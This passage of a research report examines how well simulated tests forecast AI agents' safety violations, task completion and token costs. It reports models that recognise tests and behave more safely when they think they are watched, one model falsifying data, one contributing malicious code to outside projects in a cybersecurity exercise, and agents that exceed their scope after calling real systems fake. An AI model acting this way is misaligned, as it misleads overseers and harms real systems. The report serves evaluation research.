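The results for coding are less reassuring. OpenAI found statements of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. The original runs came from several models, and Astra may mention tests more often than those models do, so the difference does not measure the simulator's realism. OpenAI considers the 42.6% realism score more informative. It also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in production and simulation. A clearer test would compare Astra's simulated runs with its real runs on the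 same kinds of task.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, and may mention it without behaving differently. Recognising a test makes a forecast wrong only if it changes the model's behaviour, which is harder to measure than whether the model recognises or mentions the test.

In early results from Joe Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), as summarised by *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, although the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models instead of asking them. It trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, to separate test prompts from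 real ones. In every model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it would score a random test prompt higher than a random real one more than 70% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore contained information that distinguishes tests from real use, but a probe can't show whether a model uses that information.

A model's statements that it is being tested are easier to monitor, but they are an incomplete measure of its awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, compares the rates of such statements in the developer's safety tests and in deployment traffic, much as Williams and colleagues did. The rates were similar except in a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. The report adds that the absence of such statements is not evidence that a model is unaware.

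In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes test awareness caused by a suspicious task from test awareness caused by a suspicious environment. To separate the two, it uses records of its staff's work with Claude Code as examples of real tasks in a real environment. If the kitchen shop's simulated database returned only round prices, the shop could fix that, but a request to refund a $50,000 kettle would look suspicious in any environment. UK AISI thinks awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable for some severe risks, because they arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do.

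Evidence on the third step comes from experiments that change a model's belief and then observe its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested in a model's chain of thought. This changed how often the model took covert actions, in which it hides misbehaviour, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that reasoning about the test can reduce covert actions and that removing this reasoning can increase them. This supports the common worry that tests make models look safer than they are.

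Later results are mixed. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues added or removed similar statements in reasoning models with public parameters and found at most small effects on the models' answers. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models may behave more safely after learning about tests in training, even if they never mention being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites all three studies.

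Together, these results give developers no standard correction to apply to a forecast. Both may be correct, because Schoen and colleagues studied covert actions in tests designed to provoke them, while Knecht and colleagues studied other models' answers. In another experiment in the same paper, researchers trained a model to add type hints, which label the kinds of data a program uses, in tests but not in real use. When they altered the model's internal activity to resemble real use, it added type hints less often. This shows that a model can learn to behave differently in tests, but the researchers deliberately trained this one to do so.

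### How far awareness could distort a forecast

The effect depends on how many simulated runs involve awareness and how much it changes the violation rate in those runs. Let a be the share of simulated runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, and let k be the factor by which that belief multiplies its chance of a violation. If the belief is almost absent in production and the affected runs are otherwise typical, the ratio of the forecast to the real rate is

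1 − a + a·k

At Astra's 9.6% awareness rate, the forecast would be only about 10% too low even if awareness prevented every violation (k = 0). If awareness made violations 20 times as likely, the forecast would be about 2.8 times the true rate.

However, the affected runs may not be typical. An agent might be most suspicious when it finds an exposed password or an unguarded system, which is also when it has the best opportunity to break a rule. Astra mentioned evaluation awareness in about 150 times as many simulated runs as had severe flags, so those runs could include nearly all the situations in which it would have committed a severe violation in real use. The forecast could then be far more than 10% too low. The true value of a is also higher than the measured one if the agent recognises some tests without mentioning it.

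OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, to check whether stated awareness explained Astra's improvement over Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so stated awareness does not explain the difference. The check can't rule out that a model recognized a test without mentioning it, or show that either model's rate of severe flags is right.

The problem is greater in tests that tempt the agent to misbehave. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at the second-highest reasoning setting reported and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Because Astra showed such high awareness of being tested, and because Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded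 that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra was aligned. Awareness has apparently continued to rise. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

### Agents that think their actions have no consequences

Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, in which case the test would overestimate the risk.

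UK AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which language models answered all of the tool calls. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. UK AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attack software projects outside the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code to them. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This small change in the instructions reduced the rate about 30-fold, so a forecast made with one set of instructions could be very wrong for an agent given another.

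Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI could not tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems.

But an agent can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. Astra could make the same mistake and do real damage with an attack it had justified by calling the target fake. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the results.

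## Task completion: simulated users compared with people

A customer-service agent can finish a task only if the customer tells it what it needs to know, so the accuracy of a completion forecast depends on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real customer. Two research groups have checked simulated users by giving the same tasks to people paid to play customers. Both found errors well above a tolerance of a few percentage points.

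### How τ-bench runs and scores a task

Both groups used τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the simulated customer has a short script to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, have any price difference put on a gift card, and find out how much money it will get back in total.

The agent doesn't see this script, but it has the shop's policy and tools that read and change a database. The customer model writes an opening message, the agent replies or calls a tool, and they take turns until the customer ends the conversation. The tools act on an actual database, so τ-bench avoids the invented results of a tool simulator.

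Afterwards, a program compares the final state of the database with the one correct result. The order must contain the cheapest lamp, and the difference must have gone to a gift card. The program also searches the agent's messages for any information the script requires, here the total refund. The run succeeds only if both checks pass, so an agent that changes the lamp correctly but never states the amount fails. A customer who forgets to mention the gift card can also make the run fail, and the score does not distinguish this from a mistake by the agent.

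### Errors that cancel in the average

Suppose half of the kitchen shop's requests are easy and half are hard. With simulated customers, the refund agent completes 90% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones. With people, it completes 70% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 60% in both cases, even though the simulation is off by 20 points for each type of request. If easy requests rise to 80% of the total after Christmas, the simulation predicts 78% completion, but the true rate is 66%.

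Calibration error includes differences in success rate that can cancel out in an average. The researcher sorts tasks into levels of difficulty and calculates Σ wᵢ|hᵢ − sᵢ|, where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of conversations at that level. In the example, the calibration error is 20 points. It is never smaller than the gap between the two average success rates. It is unrelated to calibrating a simulation to known results.

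### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulated user affects the agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, and the results with both Claude models had standard deviations of more than three points, so the size of the nine-point gap between them is uncertain. The newer models may also have seen the benchmark in training. Even so, a developer with a tolerance of 3 points could meet or miss it depending on the customer model.

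The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person played the customer in four tasks through a chat window, again with GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks came from a set of 18 that covered all levels of difficulty equally. In five simulated runs of each task, GPT-4o had completed three of the tasks zero times, three once, and so on up to three that it had completed all five times. This selection fixes the simulated success rate at 50%, so the human results can't be compared with the 67% to 76% on the full benchmark.

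With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The average forecast from simulation was only 4.8 points too high, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, which the agent never completed with the simulated customer but completed 30.8% of the time with people. It overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks, where the rate was 60% in simulation and 39.0% with people.

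Part of the 15.1 points probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They used the same five runs to set the difficulty levels and to measure the simulated success rates. A task that fails all five runs may still succeed occasionally, so its true simulated success rate is likely to be above zero. If the true rates of the shop tasks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of about 14%, and tasks with five successes about 86%. The calibration error would then be almost 9 points even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer. The size of this effect depends on how the true rates are distributed.

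A second experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and ran the 18 tasks again. Average success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. About that many would move by chance if the true success rates are spread evenly, though the researchers took the movement as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the instructions.

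Under the same assumption, the sorting problem accounts for about 14 of the 31 points of error on the hardest tasks and only 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. Each difficulty level has just three tasks, so one unusual task could produce much of the remaining error.

The sorting problem affects every group of participants, so it gives less reason to dismiss the differences between groups. The table shows the results for people aged 18 to 34. The third column is calculated from the simulated rate of 50%.

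| Participants | Success with people | Simulated rate too high by | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 0.8 points | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 9.0 points | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although one of those two groups had only 22 members. Differences between countries were not significant. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African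 American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

Attempts to correct this by telling the simulated user where it comes from had mixed results. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but raised average success to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% with real Indian participants. Similar instructions for Kenya raised the calibration error by 8.6 points. With 18 tasks and five runs of each, chance could account for much of these changes.

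### Comparing 31 simulated users with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in all 165 of the benchmark's tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The 451 people, all in the United States, formed three separate groups, and each group covered every task once. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent and tasks.

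The User-Sim Index measures how closely each model resembles people, as the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty and asks questions, and how the customer reacts when something goes wrong. These four are built from the rates at which models and people show particular behaviours. If a model shows a behaviour at rate M and people show it at rate H, the score is 200 × min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3%, which gives 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.

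The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. A few rows from the full results show that this gap comes largely from style and the survey ratings, so it is weak evidence about task completion.

| Who played the customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
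| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 8.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest calibration error of all 31 models but one of the lowest index scores. Calibration is one of six parts of the index, so cutting the error from 16 points to 8 raises the index by only 1.3. A developer who chose a simulated user by its index score would pick DeepSeek-V3.1 or GPT-5.1 over models that predicted task completion better.

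### The "easy mode" finding

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the user, and was 77.8% with one of them. The rate was below 63.6% with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following.

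One example shows how a simulated customer can help the agent. In a task about returning an air purifier, a human participant typed only a name and postcode. An identity check failed, the participant later said they were not sure which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number when the agent found it, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

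The calibration results suggest that the problem is much smaller for some models than the 77.8% figure implies. Calibration error is at least as large as the average gap, so the average success rate with GPT-4o as the customer was at most about 10 points from the human rate, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at most about 8. The median calibration error across the 31 models was 12.3 points, and the highest was 33.9, for GPT-3.5-turbo. Easy mode therefore occurs with many simulated users, but it isn't inevitable when a language model plays the customer.

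The human figure of 8.1 points mostly reflects chance, because each group of people had only one conversation per task. If the five difficulty levels contained 33 tasks each, two groups who behaved identically would still differ by roughly 8 points on this measure. A simulated user that scores close to 8 therefore has little error detectable in this study. However, the best few of the 31 models will look better than they are, because they rank high partly by luck. A developer would have to choose the model beforehand and test it on new tasks. A calibration error of 8 to 10 points would not show that the model's forecasts meet a 3-point tolerance.

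### Why the two studies give different errors

GPT-4o played the customer in both studies, but its calibration error was 15.1 points with Seshadri and colleagues' American participants and 9.6 points in Zhou and colleagues' later study. The way the studies sorted tasks by difficulty probably explains some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used each task's average success across all the simulated users, so a lucky run by one simulated user hardly affects the task's difficulty level. Their estimate is also more stable because it is based on 165 tasks rather than 18.

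The agents and the people also differed. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger agent than GPT-4o and may recover better when a customer leaves something out. Zhou and colleagues also used a model judge to remove conversations in which the participant had not followed the script well enough, which probably raised the success rate with people. Their participants all lived in the United States, and 89% had English as their main language, so the study does not test the differences between dialects and countries.

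Both studies found that simulated customers were more polite than people and that tests with them usually overestimated average task completion. Only Seshadri and colleagues report an underestimate for the hardest tasks, based on three tasks.

Neither study had people repeat the tasks with a second agent, so the results don't show whether a simulated user's error stays the same when the agent changes. A developer can correct for the error by subtracting it only if it stays the same. It may well change, because a customer who volunteers everything helps an agent that asks few questions more than one that asks for each detail in turn.

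### People playing customers and real customers

The human success rates of 45.2% and 63.6% are not production completion rates. The researchers chose the requests, gave participants scripts describing them, paid the participants and asked them to finish the conversation. The participants had no money at stake. A real customer might give up after two questions, phone the shop instead or remember a relevant detail partway through, such as that the item was a gift.

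People playing customers also cause failures that real customers would not. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched by difficulty. The customer was mainly at fault in 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% of the human failures and 48.9% of the simulated ones. Some of the human failures happened because participants misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Real customers have no script to misread, but they can be vague about what they want. Completion in production could therefore be higher or lower than with paid participants.

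τ-bench's definition of success is a further obstacle. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. In 33% of those that it scored as successes, they said the agent had failed or had only partly succeeded. The participants are not necessarily right, because they could not see the database and may have believed a false confirmation. But the benchmark can also reject an acceptable solution that differs from the expected one, and later audits found faults in some of its tasks and scoring. If a company counts completion by whether customers come back with the same problem, an accurate forecast of τ-bench success might still be a poor forecast of the company's own figure.

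### Simulated users built from real conversations

Several researchers have tried to improve simulated users by basing them on records of real people. Most test whether the simulated users' messages look more human, but messages that look more human do not necessarily make predictions of task completion more accurate.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers asked nine different assistants for help with a mathematics problem or a piece of writing. GPT-4o then extracted a profile of each person from their conversation, including message length, knowledge and willingness to ask for clarification. Giving the simulated user this profile shortened its average message in the mathematics task from 90 words to 24, much closer to the human average of 16.

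The profiles also brought the simulated users' ratings of assistants closer to people's ratings. Dou and colleagues divided the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, then compared the average ratings from simulated users and people. Adding profiles raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. Profiles of writing style alone helped little. In mathematics, the most useful information was how people interacted, such as how long their messages were and whether they asked for clarification. This suggests that imitating what people ask and leave out matters more than imitating their spelling mistakes.

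These rank correlations don't show whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulated users were trying to reproduce, an advantage that a forecaster of future conversations doesn't have. People's results also vary a good deal. In 35.3% of the 34 pairs of workers who tried the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one of the two reached the right answer.

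*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built 7,275 user profiles from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each person, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 instructions, such as to use "hmm" when hesitating, and illustrated them with the person's own words. A model judge then compared simulated conversations with the originals on five aspects. With profiles, the share of matches rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile, so the average for the other four aspects, which concern the person's manner, rose from about 7% to only 33%.

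Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to six models playing τ-bench customers. Average success fell from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on shop tasks. The change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on the model. No people carried out these tasks for comparison, so the results can't show whether the profiles brought success rates closer to those with human customers, though Zhu and colleagues present the lower rates as more realistic.

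Their examples of new failures suggest that some of the extra difficulty was artificial. In one, a customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without naming the two it meant, and the agent cancelled four. Real customers might well be this vague. In another, however, the simulated customer abandoned its goal. Its script told it to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but with a hesitant profile it agreed to cancel at the first attempt, and the benchmark counted this as the agent's failure.

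### A test of completion error

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several of these methods on 483 of the User-Sim Index study's human conversations with GPT-5.2, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. The paper also tested the researchers' own method, CUE, which learns from about 170,000 conversations to generate new combinations of habits and turns them into written instructions. A fourth method, PPol, searches for customer descriptions that make simulated conversations look human. The table shows how far each method's average success rate was from the human rate when the simulated user had no information about the individual participant.

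| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim | PPol | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 45 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 5 points | 22 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 31 points | 34 points | 12 points |

Profiles made the forecast worse in seven of the nine comparisons and clearly improved it only for CUE with Gemini. RealUserSim's four-point advantage with GPT-5.4 Mini is weak evidence in its favor, because the human rate has a margin of about 4 points either way. PPol had some of the best scores for natural-sounding messages but the largest error in every row. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that a more human-like persona doesn't necessarily produce a better stand-in for people, and recommend directly measuring how well simulated outcomes agree with human ones.

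A small experiment in the User-Sim Index study had a similar result. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Its politeness became more like people's, but it expressed too much uncertainty, and its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points.

None of the methods was good at predicting individual conversations. When CUE received a participant's finished conversation and then attempted the same task, its best score for reproducing the participant's success or failure was 0.62, where guessing scores about 0.5. CUE's scores also differed from people's outside customer service. On the writing tasks from *SimulatorArena*, the score of CUE's document differed from that of a participant's by 2.2 to 3.6 points out of ten on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for two people given the same task.

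Other recent work starts from data closer to production. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) extracts 72,296 customer profiles from real business calls in Chinese. It measures agreement with real conversations by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. *ConvApparel*, a study of clothing recommendations, reports that a simulated shopper trained only on conversations with a good system also reacted realistically to a worse one. This is useful for testing candidate agents that may be worse than the current one. Neither perplexity nor the realism of the shopper's reactions measures how often tasks are completed.

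No study described here compares task completion with simulated users to task completion with real customers in production. A company that already tests its agents on simulated customers, such as Nubank, could make that comparison from its own records if it finalized its forecast before release and applied the same success criteria to both sets of conversations.

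## Cost: tokens, retries and length of run

Simulated customers who answer every question fully can make a run shorter as well as easier, so a simulation that overestimates task completion may also underestimate cost. The underestimate can be large because an agent processes its history again at every call, so calls cost more as the run gets longer.

### The cost formula

The simple formula given earlier charged one price for all input. In practice, providers keep the results of processing text that a model has already read, and charge much less when the same text opens the next call. This is called caching. With separate prices for new and cached input, the cost of handling a request is

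Σ(a·uᵢ + r·kᵢ + b·yᵢ) + F + H

Here call i reads uᵢ new tokens and kᵢ cached tokens and writes yᵢ tokens, at prices a, r and b. Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache, which can be included in a. F is total tool fees, and H is the cost of human repair, which the cost per run leaves out. *Total Cost of Agency* (2026) points out that common monitoring tools report a call's input as a single number, so an operator can't see how much of it is accumulated history or text retrieved from memory.

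The sum covers every model call, including retries. If a call fails for a technical reason and the software resends it, the operator may pay for the same input twice. If the agent retries a step, the failed attempt also stays in the history and adds input tokens to every later call.

The cost per completed task is the total cost divided by the number of completed tasks. The shop's refund agent costs 7.56 cents per run on average, so at 80% completion each completed refund costs 9.45 cents. If each failed request also takes $5 of staff time to repair, the average request costs about $1.08, of which $1.00 is repair. An error of 3 percentage points in the completion forecast would then change the estimated cost by 15 cents per request, about twice the agent's average cost per run. But *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for agents that write software, keeps model and human costs as separate terms because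 neither is reliably larger.

Failed runs also tend to use more tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. They compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed. GPT-5 used under half a million extra tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models don't reliably detect tasks they can't solve, and so keep working on them.

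### Why longer runs cost disproportionately more

Suppose the first call reads c tokens and each call adds d tokens to the history. The second call reads c + d, the third c + 2d, and so on. Over n calls, the agent reads

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With c = 10,000 and d = 2,000, 20 calls use 580,000 tokens and 30 calls use 1,170,000, so half as many calls again doubles the input. At 20 calls, a small error in the number of calls grows about 1.7-fold. A forecast of input tokens with a 20% tolerance would survive two extra calls but not three.

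The air purifier example from the User-Sim Index study shows how a simulated customer could cause such an error. The agent needed eight turns with a person and three with GPT-4o playing the customer. With one call per turn and the same c and d as above, the conversation with the person would use 136,000 input tokens and the simulated one 36,000. Simulations can also err in the other direction, as Nubank's did when its conversations ran too long.

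A simulation with the right average number of calls can still underestimate cost if the length of its runs varies too little. If half of all runs take 10 calls and half take 30, the average input is 680,000 tokens, compared with 580,000 if every run took 20. In general, variation in run length adds d/2 times the variance of n to the average input, where n is the number of calls in a run and d is the number of tokens each call adds to the input of every later call.

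Real contexts grow by different amounts at each call, and *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for this. If one part of a run adds g tokens to the context and n calls follow, it adds n·g tokens to the total input of those calls. A 5,000-token file opened at the fifth of 30 calls adds 125,000 tokens to the later input, but only 25,000 if the agent opens it at the 25th. A tool simulator that returns unrealistically short results would therefore underestimate a run's cost, even if the agent made the right number of calls. Both formulas assume that the agent keeps its full history, so they overestimate the input of agents that delete or summarise old messages.

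### How caching changes the bill

*TraceBench* (2026) lists prices for four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Cached input costs a tenth as much as new input for three of the models and about a fifth as much for the other. The table applies the Opus prices to the example above, assuming 500 output tokens per call, no charge for storing text, and a cache that holds everything the agent has already sent.

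| Cost of a run | 20 calls | 30 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | $2.90 | $5.85 | 2.0× |
| Input with full caching | $0.51 | $0.89 | 1.8× |
| Output | $0.25 | $0.38 | 1.5× |
| Total without caching | $3.15 | $6.23 | 2.0× |
| Total with full caching | $0.76 | $1.27 | 1.7× |

Caching cuts the bill by about three quarters and makes cost less sensitive to the number of calls, but a forecaster then has to predict how much of the input will come from the cache. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) reports an evaluation of eight agents in which the cached share of input, among agents that used caching, ranged from 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 92% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. If cached input is discounted by 90%, the same input would cost 3.9 times as much with 36% cached as with 92%.

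Simulation can get this share wrong because cached text expires. Anthropic sells cache storage for different lengths of time, and Bai and colleagues used the five-minute price. A simulated customer usually replies within seconds, whereas a real one might spend ten minutes looking for a receipt. If the cache expires once, just before the 15th call of the 20-call run, the operator pays full price for another 36,000 tokens. That adds 16 cents, or 21%, to the cost of the run, which is enough by itself to put the prediction outside a 20% tolerance.

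Studies differ on which kind of token costs most. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output from Kimi K3 made up 2.7% of tokens but 51.1% of spending, with 96.3% of input coming from the cache. The models, prices and settings differed, so both results can be right. Developers have to calculate the split from their own traces and price list.

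### How much runs of the same task differ

Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with each model. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. In the expensive runs, the agent viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often, and it was no more likely to succeed than in moderately priced runs.

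Smékal measured this variation more precisely, with 15 repeats of each combination of task, wording and reasoning effort. The typical geometric standard deviation was 1.34×, so about two thirds of runs fell within a factor of 1.34 of the geometric mean. With this spread, the highest and lowest of four runs would usually differ by about 1.8×, which agrees well with the earlier result.

Cost varies more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. Across Smékal's five tasks, the median cost per task ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. With a spread of 1.34×, about nine repeats are enough to estimate the mean cost of one task to within 20%, but repeats don't help if the chosen tasks are unlike those in production. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from testing a wider range of tasks than from repeating the same ones.

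People's judgements of a task's difficulty only roughly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a programmer. The rank correlation was 0.32, and 6.7% of tasks estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

The wording of a request also affects cost. Smékal wrote each task in several versions, from a full specification to a short description of what the user wanted. The short description raised cost by 29.7% on average (90% interval 5.1% to 58.7%), with an increase of 13% on one task and 115% on another. Pasted output from a failed software test, though untidy, cost the least on four of the five tasks at low reasoning effort, probably because it showed exactly which cases had to pass. A simulation that uses only complete, well-written requests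 may still underestimate cost.

Other settings also have large effects. Raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its typical cost from 12 to 56 cents per run. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that coding agents can use far more tokens in less common programming languages. Changing the model can matter as much. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5, so the old agent's costs may poorly predict those of a candidate built on another model.

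A limit on the length of simulated runs can hide the most expensive ones. Smékal at first stopped runs after 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them, mostly those with sparse instructions. When he reran those 112 with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished. A shop that stopped simulated conversations at 20 turns but let real ones continue would have the same problem.

### Predicting cost before a run

Bai and colleagues asked each agent to estimate its own token use before starting a task. The agent could inspect the code and use its tools, but had to return an estimate instead of a solution. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task itself, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much as the task.

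A statistical model trained on past runs can give more reliable error margins than agents give for themselves. Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models and trained their system, TokenCast, to predict token use. The 90% intervals it predicted before a run contained the actual total 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own intervals. TokenCast's intervals were about twice as wide as the agents'.

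Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast's single-number forecasts with those of the best of four other methods for each of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Before the run, TokenCast had a larger error in 15 of them, and its error was 2.2% larger on average. Once calls had finished and it could update its forecast, its error was 27.8% smaller than the other method's. Apparently, most of what determines the cost of an open-ended task can be seen only while the agent is working.

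In one comparison, TokenCast's direct forecast, made before a run, had an error only 18% smaller than always predicting the median of past runs. Token use is also easier to predict for some kinds of work than for others. For GPT-5.4, the average error was 4.2% of average token use on questions about long documents, where the documents probably make up most of the input, and 15.8% on general knowledge questions.

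Running a new task once makes its cost much easier to predict. Smékal learned from four tasks how cost changes with wording and reasoning effort, then predicted the cost of a fifth under each combination of the two. The median error was 161% without a run of the new task. It fell to 36% after one trial run, which cost 11 cents, and to 25% after ten. With one trial, a developer would still have to multiply the forecast by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in 90% of cases. The method suits a job that an agent will repeat many times, such as a nightly report. It is little use for a customer's single request, because the trial run would already complete the request. It was also tested on only five tasks and one model.

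These studies mostly predict the cost of individual tasks, which operators need to set a spending limit for each run. A monthly bill is easier to forecast because independent errors largely cancel. If the standard deviation of the cost per run is 1.5 times the mean, the average over 10,000 independent runs has a standard error of 1.5% of the mean. A consistent bias does not cancel, however, so adding up the agents' own low estimates would underestimate the bill.

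Researchers have also begun to predict the computing resources used by agents that work in sequence, where one agent's output becomes another's input. *Maestro* (2026) predicts the length of each reply from the agent's role, its position in the workflow and the text it receives. It first predicts whether the agent will call a tool, because tool calls are usually shorter than replies to users. It then converts the predicted length into running time and memory. A forecast for agents working at the same time would also have to include the resources they use to coordinate.

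### Simulating the machines

A company that runs a model on its own or rented graphics processors (GPUs) pays for machine time instead of tokens. Its cost depends on how many GPUs it needs to answer quickly enough. Each GPU processes the input, stores the results in memory for reuse, and then generates the output one token at a time. It works on several requests at once, so one long input can delay the others. When memory is full, the GPU may have to discard stored results and calculate them again.

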